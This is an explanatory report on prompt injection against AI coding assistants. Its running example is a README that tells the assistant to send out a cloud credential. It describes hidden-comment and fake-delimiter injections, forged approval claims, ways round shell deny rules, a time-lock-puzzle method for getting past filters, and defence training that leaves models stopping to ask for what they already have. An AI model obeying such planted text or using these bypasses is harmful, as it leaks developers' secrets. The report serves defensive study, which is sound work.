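# What can be guaranteed against prompt injection and local compromise in AI coding assistants

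## What a coding assistant reads, what it can do and where its rules sit

An AI coding assistant is a language model connected to tools that read and change files, run commands and fetch outside content for a software developer. Familiar examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) dates plain code completion to 2020–2022, chat-based help to 2022–2024 and assistants that act on their own to the years since. Code completion tools only suggested code, and a programmer had to accept a suggestion before it took effect. Current assistants can install packages, delete directories or push code to a server.

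That allows prompt injection, which is text placed in what a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction or a valid authorisation. Here it arrives through documents unless stated otherwise. A separate danger is local compromise, where an attacker's code already runs on the developer's machine with the developer's rights or higher. Such an attacker doesn't need to influence the model. Vendors and users set up policy layers against both dangers. A policy layer is any rule or check meant to decide what the assistant may accept or do, from a sentence in a prompt to a list of permitted commands. What a layer can guarantee depends mostly on where it sits and what makes the decision there.

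### The working loop

This report uses one example throughout. A developer downloads a project from a public repository without reading its README, the text file that introduces the project to newcomers, and asks the assistant to fix a failing test. The README contains a line telling AI tools to send the machine's cloud credential to an outside address as part of the set-up. The assistant can run commands, reach the network and read the file that holds the credential.

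From the request onwards, the assistant works in a loop:

1. The software around the model assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives before it produces its next output. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the name "harness" for this surrounding software.
2. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request such as "run this command" or "write this file".
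3. The harness checks the tool call against its rules and, if they permit it, carries it out.
4. The harness adds the result to the context, and the model produces its next output.

Anthropic illustrates the loop with almost the same task, in which the assistant runs the test suite, reads the errors, finds, reads and edits the relevant source files, and runs the tests again. Other products work similarly. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the loop in Codex as one that all AI agents share, and OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

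The model only produces text, and ordinary software acts on that text, so a program could refuse any tool call before it runs. But whatever a tool call returns, including an error message that a stranger wrote, enters the same context as the developer's request. The next section explains why models have trouble keeping the two apart. In the example, the model will quite likely open the README to find out how to run the tests, and the stranger's line then becomes part of the context it works from.

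### Who can write what the model reads

| What enters the context | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| The user's request | The developer, and the author of anything the developer pastes in |
| The system prompt (standing instructions for the model) | The vendor, or the operator who deploys the assistant |
| Project instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or .cursorrules | Anyone whose change the project accepted; sometimes the assistant itself |
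| Source code, READMEs, changelogs | The project's authors and the authors of the packages it uses |
| Issues, proposed changes and comments | On a public project, usually anyone with an account |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and on many sites its visitors |
| Command output and error messages | The author of the program that ran, and of any data it prints |
| Tool descriptions and tool results | The operator of the tool server, who may change a description after the developer approved it |
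| Saved memory | The assistant, in earlier sessions |

Untrusted content is any text the assistant reads that someone other than the user or operator could have written. When the project comes from a stranger, that includes most of this table. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, covers much the same entry points. Text from them can act as instructions, but how often it does has to be tested by experiment, so the cheat sheet's wording that these texts "all become instructions when the agent reads them" is too strong. The list of entry points is valid regardless of how often this happens.

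Developers write their own rules for the assistant in project instruction files, which Claude Code loads in every session. These files are copied along with the repository, so in a downloaded project they contain a stranger's instructions. An attacker who could hide an instruction in a README could put it in AGENTS.md instead, where the assistant may load it automatically. OWASP recommends reviewing changes to such files as strictly as changes to the build pipeline.

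### Where the rules sit

A model-based control is a policy layer whose decision comes from a language model or a trained classifier. A deterministic control follows fixed rules outside any model, such as a file permission or a network block. Sorted that way, the layers along the loop look like this:

| Layer | Where it acts | What decides | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules in the system prompt or instruction files | In the context | The model's reading of them | Model-based |
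| Trained preferences | Inside the model | The model's weights | Model-based |
| Content classifier | On a tool result, before the model reads it | A trained classifier | Model-based |
| Permission rules, including command allowlists | Between tool call and execution | Pattern matching on the call | Deterministic |
| Action reviewer | Between tool call and execution | A second model | Model-based |
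| Approval prompt | Between tool call and execution | A fixed rule or a model triggers the question; a person answers it | Neither, strictly |
| Sandbox | While a command runs | The operating system or a virtual machine | Deterministic |

Some developers train models to rank the system prompt above the user's instructions and both above text from tools. Maloyan and Namiot conclude that this reduces attacks without eliminating them. Written rules also depend on the model's trained preferences, because nothing in a prompt forces the model to follow it. According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation of autumn 2026, text in the prompt or in CLAUDE.md shapes what the model attempts, while the harness enforces the permission rules. A rule that the developer states only in conversation is weaker still, because the harness replaces the conversation with a summary when the context fills up, and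 the summary may omit the rule.

Claude Code has three types of permission rule. A deny rule blocks a tool call, an ask rule asks the user for approval, and an allow rule lets the call through. The harness checks them in that order, without using a model. A rule for shell commands matches the command's text, and the same command can be written in many ways. For example, a rule against commands that begin with "git push" misses the same push with an option placed before the word "push". Anthropic therefore warns that a deny rule on a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program". File rules have a similar gap. A rule against reading a secrets file stops the assistant's own file tools and recognised commands such as "cat", but not a Python script that opens the file itself.

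Claude Code used to ask the user about any action that its rules didn't settle. In August 2026 Anthropic began to make "auto mode", in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place, the default. By November Anthropic listed it as the built-in starting mode for terminal and VS Code sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives as a reason that users approved 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that many clicked through without reading. Most of those prompts were probably harmless, so the figure is little guide to how many dangerous commands people approved, but it does suggest that approval prompts offer weak protection.

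The reviewing model receives the user's messages, most tool calls and the content of CLAUDE.md. Anthropic strips tool results from this input, so the README in the example cannot reach the reviewing model directly. A hostile CLAUDE.md presumably could. A separate classifier scans tool results before the main model reads them, and when it flags something, the harness adds a warning to the context. The warning is also text, so it works only if the main model acts on it.

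A sandbox is an environment enforced by the operating system or a virtual machine that limits which files, networks and processes a program can reach. According to a University of Vermont guide for its own users, updated in August 2026, Claude Code's permission rules run inside the assistant's own process, while the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the sandbox on shell commands and every process they start. The guide notes that this sandbox doesn't govern the assistant's built-in tool for reading files. In Claude Code, users set up the sandbox themselves.

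OpenAI arranges the layers in the opposite order. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (June 2026 version), Codex on a developer's machine runs in an operating-system sandbox by default, with network access off and writing limited to the project folder and temporary directories. Within the project, the folders that hold version history and Codex's own settings stay read-only. An approval policy governs requests to go beyond those limits. The user answers these requests by default, or an optional reviewer agent can do so instead, but actions that stay inside the sandbox get no extra review. Teaching slides from UT Austin summarize the two layers as "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?", and the first question seems the better place to start when reading any vendor's documentation.

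Suppose the model follows the README and proposes a command that sends the credential out. In Claude Code's auto mode with no sandbox, the reviewing model checks the command before it runs. It should block the command, since Anthropic's default blocks include sending sensitive data to outside addresses, but if it errs, the command runs with the developer's rights. In Codex with its June defaults, the command cannot reach the network unless a person or the reviewer agent approves an exception. The running example therefore assumes a Codex user who has switched on network access or a Claude Code user who has not set up the sandbox.

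The example also contains a second route to the credential, which doesn't depend on the README or on the model misreading anything. The developer asked for a fix to a failing test, so the assistant will run the project's tests, which a stranger wrote. An allow rule for "npm test", a common command for starting a test suite, matches the command whatever the test files contain. The tests could open the credential file and send its contents elsewhere.

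### Local compromise and the checker that sees everything

Without a sandbox, running that test suite can by itself produce a local compromise. The damage may equal that of a successful prompt injection, and OWASP rates a compromised agent as equivalent to a compromised developer workstation. Both are so serious because developers need elevated privileges to do their work, as Gumbley and Ryan point out in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*. An injected document has to work through the model and whatever checks follow it, whereas code that already runs as the developer can open the credential file or edit the assistant's settings directly. Maloyan and Namiot's threat model assumes that the attacker has no access to the user's machine beyond what the assistant exposes, so results obtained under it don't carry over to a compromised machine.

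Computer security had terms for this problem long before language models. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that checks every relevant action, cannot be tampered with and is small enough to examine fully. The trusted computing base is the wider set of hardware, software and configuration that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold, so only faults inside that set can break the claim.

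The harness of a coding assistant meets Anderson's conditions poorly. It receives every tool call, but once it has started the test suite, it doesn't see which files the tests open. It usually runs as an ordinary program under the developer's account, where other programs under the same account can interfere with it. It is also a large product that is updated often. The operating system's kernel comes closer to meeting the first two conditions, because every attempt to open a file or a network connection goes through it, but mainstream kernels are far too big to examine fully. A model-based control fails more clearly. If the credential's safety depends on the model declining to follow instructions in the README, the model's weights are part of the trusted computing base, and nobody can currently inspect them to the standard Anderson had in mind.

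### Three meanings of "guarantee"

A defence claim is a statement by a developer, vendor or evaluator about what a protection achieves. Many such claims use or imply the word "guarantee", which can mean at least three different things.

A guarantee can mean that the credential never leaks, whatever anyone does. No serious vendor offers this. Anthropic writes that "no system is completely immune to all attacks", and such a guarantee would have to cover stolen laptops and processor flaws.

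A guarantee can mean **no case under stated assumptions**. If a process has no route to the network, it cannot send the credential anywhere, provided that the kernel works as designed, the configuration is right and no other program passes the data on. This is a guarantee by construction, a claim that the way a system is built makes an outcome impossible. The most rigorous way to support such a claim is formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system's code, or a model of the system, has a stated property. The guarantee depends heavily on its assumptions, which tend to be scattered across product documentation. Anthropic advises users who want "a hard guarantee" to add a deny rule instead of stating a limit in conversation. That advice is sound, but only under conditions given on the permissions page. The command has to appear in a form the rule matches. On a machine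 without managed settings or a Team or Enterprise login, the user must also not have installed a "mod", an add-on that can approve a call the rule refuses.

The third meaning is **few cases in a test**. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against Claude Code in auto mode. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts achieved the attacker's stated goal against any of the three Claude models tested, an attack success rate of zero. After *n* independent trials without a success, a common rule of thumb puts the 95% upper bound on the true rate at about 3/*n*, or 0.4% for 720 trials. But ten runs of one scenario are hardly independent, and counting the 72 scenarios instead raises the bound to about 4%. Either figure applies only to attacks like those in the test, which had been tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The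 test puts no bound on the success rate of adaptive attacks, which are designed or revised with knowledge of the defence they face.

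## How text in a document comes to act as an instruction

Before the README's line about the credential can do any harm, four things have to happen in turn.

1. The line reaches the assistant when the model opens the README, which any contributor to the repository can change, as *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) points out. A harness that kept strangers' files away from the model would stop the attack here, but then the model couldn't fix the test either.
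2. The line joins the user's request in one sequence. The model processes its whole context as a single run of tokens, the word fragments in which it handles text. A barrier inside the model that kept file text from ever working as a command would stop the attack. Current models have no such barrier.
3. The model treats the line as part of the task. People often set up a project before running its tests, so a line about set-up looks relevant. A model that recognised that no test fix requires sending out a cloud credential would ignore the line, but whether it does so is a matter of the model's judgement.
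4. The model outputs a tool call. Here a check outside the model can refuse the command, whatever led to it.

The last step can take several forms. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes injected text that changes which tools run from text that changes the values passed to them, and *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) adds that it can also change how the model interprets earlier results. The model might propose an extra command that sends the credential out, or it might run a set-up command that the project needs but with the stranger's address filled in, which a reviewer would find harder to spot.

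### Text that the developer cannot see

The developer in the example skipped the README, but reading it on the project's web page might not have helped. READMEs are usually written in Markdown, a simple markup language, and the web page shows a rendered version that leaves out comments. The model normally receives the source text, including the comments. Maloyan and Namiot describe an attack that exploits the same difference in GitHub issues. Other formats can hide text from a person as white text on a white background or characters with no visible width, but the model still receives it.

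A harness could narrow the gap by showing the developer exactly what the model receives, or by deleting comments from a README before the model reads it. Deleting them from source code would be a bad idea, because the assistant needs them to understand the code. The attack can also work with visible text, since hiding the line mainly keeps people from noticing it, and nobody was looking in the example.

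### Role markers are learned cues

The provider's software wraps each message in special tokens that mark it as the system prompt, the user's message or a tool's output, and a file's author normally can't produce genuine ones. Nothing in the model enforces these roles, whereas a compiler with type checking rejects a program that uses a piece of text where a command belongs. A role marker is another token in the sequence, and it influences the output only as far as training has made the model respond to it. The wording of the text influences the output through the same weights.

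Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, compared how role markers and the text itself affect the role a model assigns to the text. They placed identical web text inside different role markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because the text was the same each time, the classifier could learn only the marker's effect. They then applied it to user messages from 200 real conversations, wrapped in the marker for tool output. In the four open models they tested, the classifier still gave "user" an average probability of 76–88%, and "tool" never got more than 20%. A plain sentence claiming that the text came from the user also raised the "user" probability. Across 1,000 attempted injections, attacks succeeded more often when that probability was higher.

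Ye and colleagues conclude that "the boundary does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal representations. That is probably too strong, because the four models had only 20 to 120 billion parameters and larger ones may differ. In another of their tests, most models ignored ordinary injections almost every time. Ye and colleagues attribute this to memorised attack patterns, which would explain why injections with unfamiliar wording succeeded much more often. Their measurements do show that the style of a text can override the marker around it, which an enforced type would never allow.

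The punctuation inside a tool result has the same weakness. When an assistant fetches comments from a website, quotation marks and braces separate each author's name from the comment. A parser, a program that splits structured text by fixed rules, recognises only exact delimiters, but a model estimates from context where one field ends and the next begins. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* that models often accept imitation delimiters that a parser would treat as plain text.

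### The comparison with SQL injection

Programmers have already solved this kind of problem in databases. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C explains why he doesn't expect the solution to carry over to prompt injection.

Programs use SQL to give commands to a database. Suppose a website builds a command by pasting a visitor's name into a template. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change what the command does, for example so that it returns every customer's record. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with an empty slot and supplies the name separately, so the command's structure is settled before the name is added. Even if the name contains valid SQL, the database still handles it as a name.

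The harness keeps a tool result as a separate message, but this doesn't give the model a separate slot for data, because software joins the messages into one token sequence before the model processes them. From then on, as David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". The model predicts a likely continuation of all the text so far, and no part of the model handles commands differently from data. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the way developers can mitigate SQL injection. His argument is based on how current models work, so it doesn't rule out a differently built model with a separate input for data, though such a model would still have to use what it reads to be helpful.

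Prompt injection has also been compared to the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own rights on behalf of someone who has fewer. In the textbook case, which Norm Hardy described in 1988, a compiler was allowed to write to certain system files. A user asked it to save some output and named the system's billing file as the destination. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

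In the running example, the assistant is the deputy. It has the developer's rights on the machine, while whoever wrote the README has none. The classical problem can be solved because the compiler knows who supplied each file name and can check whether that person may write to the file. A language model's tool call carries no such record. The model produces it from the whole context, so neither the developer nor the harness can reliably tell whether the user's request or the README led to it. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of hoping for a complete fix.

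### Why the assistant cannot ignore instructions in files

An obvious remedy is a rule that text in files never counts as an instruction. This is sensible for a program that only summarises documents, and *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) recommends training models to behave this way on such tasks, so that they summarise the text whatever it says.

A coding assistant can't work like this, because much of the information it needs comes as instructions. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of GitHub repositories, reports that projects use AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md to specify which commands to run, what a proposed change must contain and when it is finished. Build guides list the packages to install first. An error message may name a missing package and give the command to install it, and a good assistant will often run that command. Sometimes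 this goes wrong without any attacker. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) calls it "accidental" injection when a model acts on instructions meant for a human reader.

In the example, the README's genuine line about running the tests and the planted line about the credential are in the same file and have the same grammatical form. A rule based on where the text came from will accept both or reject both.

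Making an exception for project instruction files doesn't help with a downloaded project, because a stranger wrote those too. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes how their text also stays in the prompt throughout the working loop. Claude Code and Codex both put these files in a user message, and Claude Code adds an introduction saying the model must follow them exactly. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested how much weight this gives them. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention, such as printing status messages, while all the existing code used another, such as logging them. The two assistants followed the file in 90.1% of 720 choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file.

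Xu and Wu attribute this to the file arriving as an instruction and the code arriving as tool output, which models learn to rank lower. The experiment can't quite establish that, because they never sent the same sentence both ways. The file contained orders while the code contained only an example, so the wording may explain part of the result. The conventions were also harmless, so it is unclear how often either assistant would obey a file that contained a request for a credential. But if their explanation is right, the more reliably a model gives priority to instruction files, the more influence a stranger can gain by writing one.

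A careful human developer would check whether the action each line describes fits the task. Running a test command fits the task of fixing a test, but sending a cloud credential to an unknown address doesn't. Models can make this judgement too, and often do.

### Orders and false assertions

That judgement becomes harder when the planted text doesn't order anything. Instead of requesting the credential, an attacker could write in the README that the developer's employer has approved the project's set-up service to receive credentials. If this were true, sending the credential might be a reasonable part of setting up the project. The attack could therefore work if the model treated the claim as true, even if it didn't mistake the sentence for an instruction.

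Choi and colleagues draw a related distinction between instruction injection and what they call agent data injection. Suppose a model receives an instruction *I*, trusted data *T* and untrusted data *U*, and an attacker has placed text *A* inside *U*. An instruction injection succeeds when the model's output is roughly what it would have been with *A* inside *I*, and an agent data injection succeeds when the output is roughly what it would have been with *A* inside *T*. In an agent data injection, the assistant carries on with the user's task but works from false facts. For instance, it may mistake a stranger's comment on an issue for the project maintainer's and run the command that the comment recommends. Existing defences mostly separate instructions from data, and in Choi and colleagues' tests, some that stopped nearly every instruction injection let through up to half of the data injections.

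A harness could handle some of these cases, because it can look up who wrote the comment. A claim of permission is harder to check. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. An assistant that ignores all such claims will fail to pay refunds that the department head did approve, but one that believes them will pay anyone who claims approval.

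Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause, which in one version claimed that the assistant already had authority to act and in the other made no such claim. Two classifiers built to detect prompt injection could hardly tell the versions apart. This is not very surprising, since the emails contained none of the phrases typical of an attack, and the classifiers had no information about what the user had permitted. To decide whether a permission is real, the assistant needs evidence from outside the document, such as the user's own request or a record of approvals. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue informally that no fixed policy can get every case of this sort right. The next section looks at stricter proofs of that claim.

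### Attempts to teach or mark the boundary

Researchers have tried to give models the missing distinction, either by changing the input or by changing the model's weights. To compare such attempts, it helps to have a measure of how well a model separates instructions from data. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed one. They treat a model *g* as a function with one input for instructions and one for data. Take a task *s*, some data *d* and a probe *x*, which is a short additional request. The separation score is

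sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ],

where D measures how different two distributions of outputs are and E is the average over many examples. A model that simply joined its two inputs would produce the same output wherever the probe was, and would score zero.

One practical test of whether a model treats text in its data as an instruction uses a probe, a request whose answer should contain a telltale word. In one example, the task is to classify the sentiment of a text about a product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the probe was in the data and the word "murder" appears in the answer, the model carried out the probe instead of analysing it. The score counts only cases in which the model answers the probe when it is among the instructions. It is the share of those cases in which the model doesn't answer the probe when it is in the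 data. None of the models tested on 9,160 such examples scored high. Better prompts and additional training either did little for the score or made the models less useful.

A perfect score may not be the right goal for a coding assistant, because running the README's genuine test command means acting on an instruction found in data. Abdelnabi, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, and Bagdasarian now argue that strictly separating instructions from data breaks tasks that agents are supposed to do.

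Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues developed at Microsoft, changes only the input. The software marks the untrusted text, and the system prompt explains the mark and asks the model not to obey anything that carries it. The mark can be a pair of delimiters around the text, a special character in place of every space, or an encoding of the whole text that the model must decode. Hines and colleagues found that the request alone had a modest effect at best, and that an attacker who knows the delimiters can imitate them. Replacing the spaces worked much better, reducing the success rate of a simple attack on GPT-3.5 from about 50% to about 3%. They caution that this method may not suit code, presumably because spaces carry meaning there. They suggest encoding the text instead, but only for models that can decode it reliably.

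Google's researchers later tested a variant that inserts a mark every eight characters. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it worked mainly because the marks broke up the tokens of typical attack phrases. If so, the model had not learned much about where the text came from, and the marks would be less effective against an attack in unfamiliar words. The NCSC post still recommends marking as a way to make injection harder, which seems about right.

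Training a model to follow the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of message sources, changes its weights. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way. For compatible instructions, they split a request into parts, placed the parts at different ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the request whole. For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained it to answer as if the lower-ranking one weren't there. They treated instructions unrelated to the task, and every instruction in a tool result, as conflicting, although they warn that a model that never followed lower-ranking instructions would be much less useful.

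OpenAI's 2026 version uses reinforcement learning. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) defines the rule precisely. It starts with all possible responses and goes down the ranks from system to developer, user and tool. At each rank, it keeps only the responses that satisfy that rank's instructions, or skips the rank if none would be left. During training, a second model writes low-ranking messages meant to make the first model break the rule, tries them out and revises them. A short program then checks whether the first model's response obeyed the higher rank. For GPT-5-Mini, the share of responses that did so rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on average across 16 tests. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, the attackers who matter most, the share rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, which still leaves about one failure in eight.

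The rule has a gap even if a model follows it perfectly. In the running example, the user asked for a passing test and said nothing about credentials. The model can satisfy both the user and the README, so under the rule it should send the credential. A conflict arises only if a higher-ranked instruction, such as a line in the system prompt, forbids sending it. OpenAI's published rules for its models close this gap by giving tool output no authority, which brings back the difficulty with build guides and error messages.

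Researchers keep refining the method. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five ranks and penalises violations near the top more heavily. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) constructs new training examples and describes an earlier attempt to adjust only the parts of the network that respond to conflicting instructions. In all of these approaches, the model still learns the ranking.

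*SecAlign* (2024) also changes the weights, but it trains on pairs of answers. Its successor, *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), builds these pairs by inserting a second, unrelated task at a random place in the data for the first. The original model answers each task separately. Training then makes the answer to the real task more likely and the answer to the inserted one less likely. This teaches the model to disregard tasks that appear in data, but it never rewards the model for acting on something useful it finds there.

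The omission makes the model less useful, according to Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*. In their example, a model had to change a password and found the verification code through its tools. Before defensive training, the model entered the code and finished the job. Afterward, it stopped and asked the user for the code, although it had been told to complete the task without help. On AgentDojo, a collection of agent tasks with planted injections, a newer version called SecAlign++ resisted almost all attacks, but its completion rate on ordinary tasks was 7 percentage points lower.

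Dhouib and colleagues' own method uses a copy of the original model as the teacher. They add an injection to a tool result and train the model to give each next token the same probability that the teacher gave it without the injection. The examples include many tasks that require following legitimate guidance from a tool. One model trained this way resisted attacks as well as SecAlign++ and lost only 1 point on ordinary tasks. This looks like the most promising result for coding assistants so far, but they tested only fixed attacks, written without reference to the trained model. The drop from fixed to adaptive attacks in OpenAI's tests suggests waiting for results against adaptive attacks before relying on this method.

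Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found another side effect when they gave their emails to a SecAlign model with 70 billion parameters. The user had asked only for a summary, so the model should not have sent any replies. The original Llama model sent a reply in 54% of cases when the email claimed authority and in 50% when it didn't. After SecAlign training, the figures were 88% and 85%. Both rose by about the same amount, so the training seems to have made the model go beyond the user's request more often in general, rather than give more weight to claims of authority. Neither model sent anything in response to emails with blunter injections. But when the user also asked for a warning about suspicious content, the original model flagged 90% of these injections and the SecAlign model only 55%. A developer who asks a SecAlign-trained model whether a README looks safe may therefore get a worse answer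 than the original model would have given.

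## What theory says about a complete policy layer

A policy layer is complete if it stops every harmful action, so a layer that denies every tool call is complete. With that layer, the README's planted line could do no damage, but the assistant couldn't fix the test either. A proof that no complete layer exists therefore has to require the layer to be useful in some way. The known proofs use different definitions of "useful" and cover different kinds of layers, and some cover much less than their papers' titles suggest.

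### Two situations that look the same

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian back their informal argument with a short theorem. In one possible situation, the README's claim that the employer has approved the set-up service is true, and sending the credential is appropriate. In another, a stranger made the claim up. The assistant's observation is the same in both situations. It includes everything available to the assistant when it decides: the conversation, its memory, all tool results and the outcome of any checks.

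A policy gives each observation a probability *p* of acting. The observation is the same whether the claim is true or false, so *p* is the same in both situations. The policy wrongly acts with probability *p* if the claim is false, and wrongly refuses with probability 1 − *p* if it is true. These two error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. A policy that never randomises is certain to fail in one of the two situations.

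The proof holds for any policy that relies only on this observation, whether the policy is a language model, a fixed rule or a human reviewer. A more capable model would do better only if it found further evidence.

How to trade one error against the other depends on what each costs. Take an invented example with 1,000 requests that look identical, one of which is false. Wrongly refusing a genuine request costs 1 unit, perhaps a few minutes of a developer's time, and wrongly acting on the false one costs *L* units. The average cost per request is

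0.001 × *p* × *L* + 0.999 × (1 − *p*).

| Policy | Average cost if *L* = 500 | Average cost if *L* = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept all (*p* = 1) | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Toss a coin (*p* = ½) | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Refuse all (*p* = 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The cost is linear in *p*, so one of the two extremes always minimises it. Accepting everything is best when *L* is below 999, and refusing everything is best when *L* is above 999. An organisation that misjudges the damage by a factor of four could therefore choose the opposite of its best policy.

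The share of false requests isn't fixed either. An attacker who notices that the assistant accepts everything can send more of them, and with *L* = 500, a second false request per 1,000 is enough to make the average loss slightly lower if the assistant refuses everything. With one false request per 1,000, a check that always told true claims from false ones would reduce the average loss by up to 0.5 units per request if *L* is 500, and by about twice that if *L* is 2,000.

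Since the proof is simple, the argument depends on whether such pairs of situations occur in practice. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say the theorem doesn't show that these pairs exist in every deployment. Whether they do depends on what the agent can verify, what the attacker controls and which norm decides whether an action is appropriate. For example, if the agent could check a record of approvals that the attacker couldn't edit, the two situations would no longer look the same.

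A pair can also be missing because the action is never appropriate. If no legitimate task requires the assistant to send this particular credential anywhere, the theorem allows a rule that blocks every attempt to send it without blocking any legitimate task. The trade-off still applies to general judgements about claims of permission.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect ambiguous cases to become more common as agents act with less supervision, because an attacker can invent any number of contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them. The theorem doesn't prove this prediction, but their attack experiments do show models accepting forged approvals.

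### Filters that are weaker than the model

In that theorem, the policy lacks information. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, show that a filter can also fail when the prompt contains all the information needed to judge it, because judging it would take too long.

Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. In the classic version, the solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*. The result is

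*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*,

where *n* is the product of two large primes. Whoever chose the primes knows a shortcut. Cryptographers assume that everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and that extra processors don't help.

The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction with the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like random bits. A language model uses random bits to choose its words, so the attacker feeds these bits to a model that writes innocent prompts, and the result reads like any other. The target model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter that runs much faster than the target model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one. Ball and colleagues rule out a filter that simply rejects everything by requiring that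 it accept innocent prompts with high probability.

The theorem constructs both the prompts and the model. For any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there exist an attacker and a model for which no fast filter works. This doesn't show that every model has such prompts. An ordinary coding assistant has no procedure for recovering the hidden bits, so it would presumably answer the innocent text. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography often looked artificial before someone exploited them. They cite the 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts, in which attackers stole more than $60 million. Their argument is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but it isn't evidence about any current model.

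A milder form of the same gap seems quite likely in practice, since a large model may be able to read an encoding or a rare language that a small classifier can't. A filter as capable as the model would close the gap. Ball and colleagues object that such a filter could replace the model, and that one would still have to make sure the filter was aligned. Their objection is strong in their setting, where nobody trusts the model, but weaker for prompt injection, where the documents are hostile and the model usually isn't. A second copy of the same model can still be a useful reviewer if the harness withholds tool results from it, as Claude Code's auto mode does with its reviewing model.

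Ball and colleagues also prove that filters on a model's output can fail even if they run longer than the model. The proof constructs both the model and the standard of harm, and the filter can't consult that standard. They note that output filters are trivial to build wherever harm is easy to recognise. Harm from a coding assistant is sometimes easy to recognise. For example, a filter can detect a command that openly sends the credential file to an unlisted address, whatever prompt led to it. Their conclusion that "safety cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals" is therefore too broad for coding assistants, where a check can act on a tool call and a sandbox can limit what the call does.

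### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study a defence that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. Their result needs no cryptography. Let *X* be the space of all prompts, and let *f*(*x*) be a continuous score for how harmful the model's behaviour is on prompt *x*. A prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold τ. The defence *D* turns each prompt *x* into *D*(*x*), and it should have three properties:

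- **Continuity:** similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- **Utility preservation:** *D*(*x*) = *x* for every safe prompt.
- **Completeness:** *f*(*D*(*x*)) < τ for every prompt.

No defence has all three if *X* is connected, meaning that it is in one piece, and contains both safe and unsafe prompts. (The proof also needs the mild technical condition that any two points of *X* have separate neighbourhoods.)

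For example, suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each prompt's score is the number itself, and τ is 0.5. The defence leaves 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged because they are safe. Because the defence is continuous, it must leave 0.5 unchanged too. But 0.5 isn't below the threshold, so the defence isn't complete.

The general proof has the same steps. *D* leaves every safe prompt unchanged and is continuous, so it also leaves every limit of safe prompts unchanged. Because *X* is connected and the safe prompts form an open set that is neither empty nor all of *X*, at least one of those limits, *z*, is not safe. Its score can't exceed τ, since it is a limit of safe prompts, and can't be below τ, since it isn't safe. So *f*(*z*) = τ and *D*(*z*) = *z*, which contradicts completeness.

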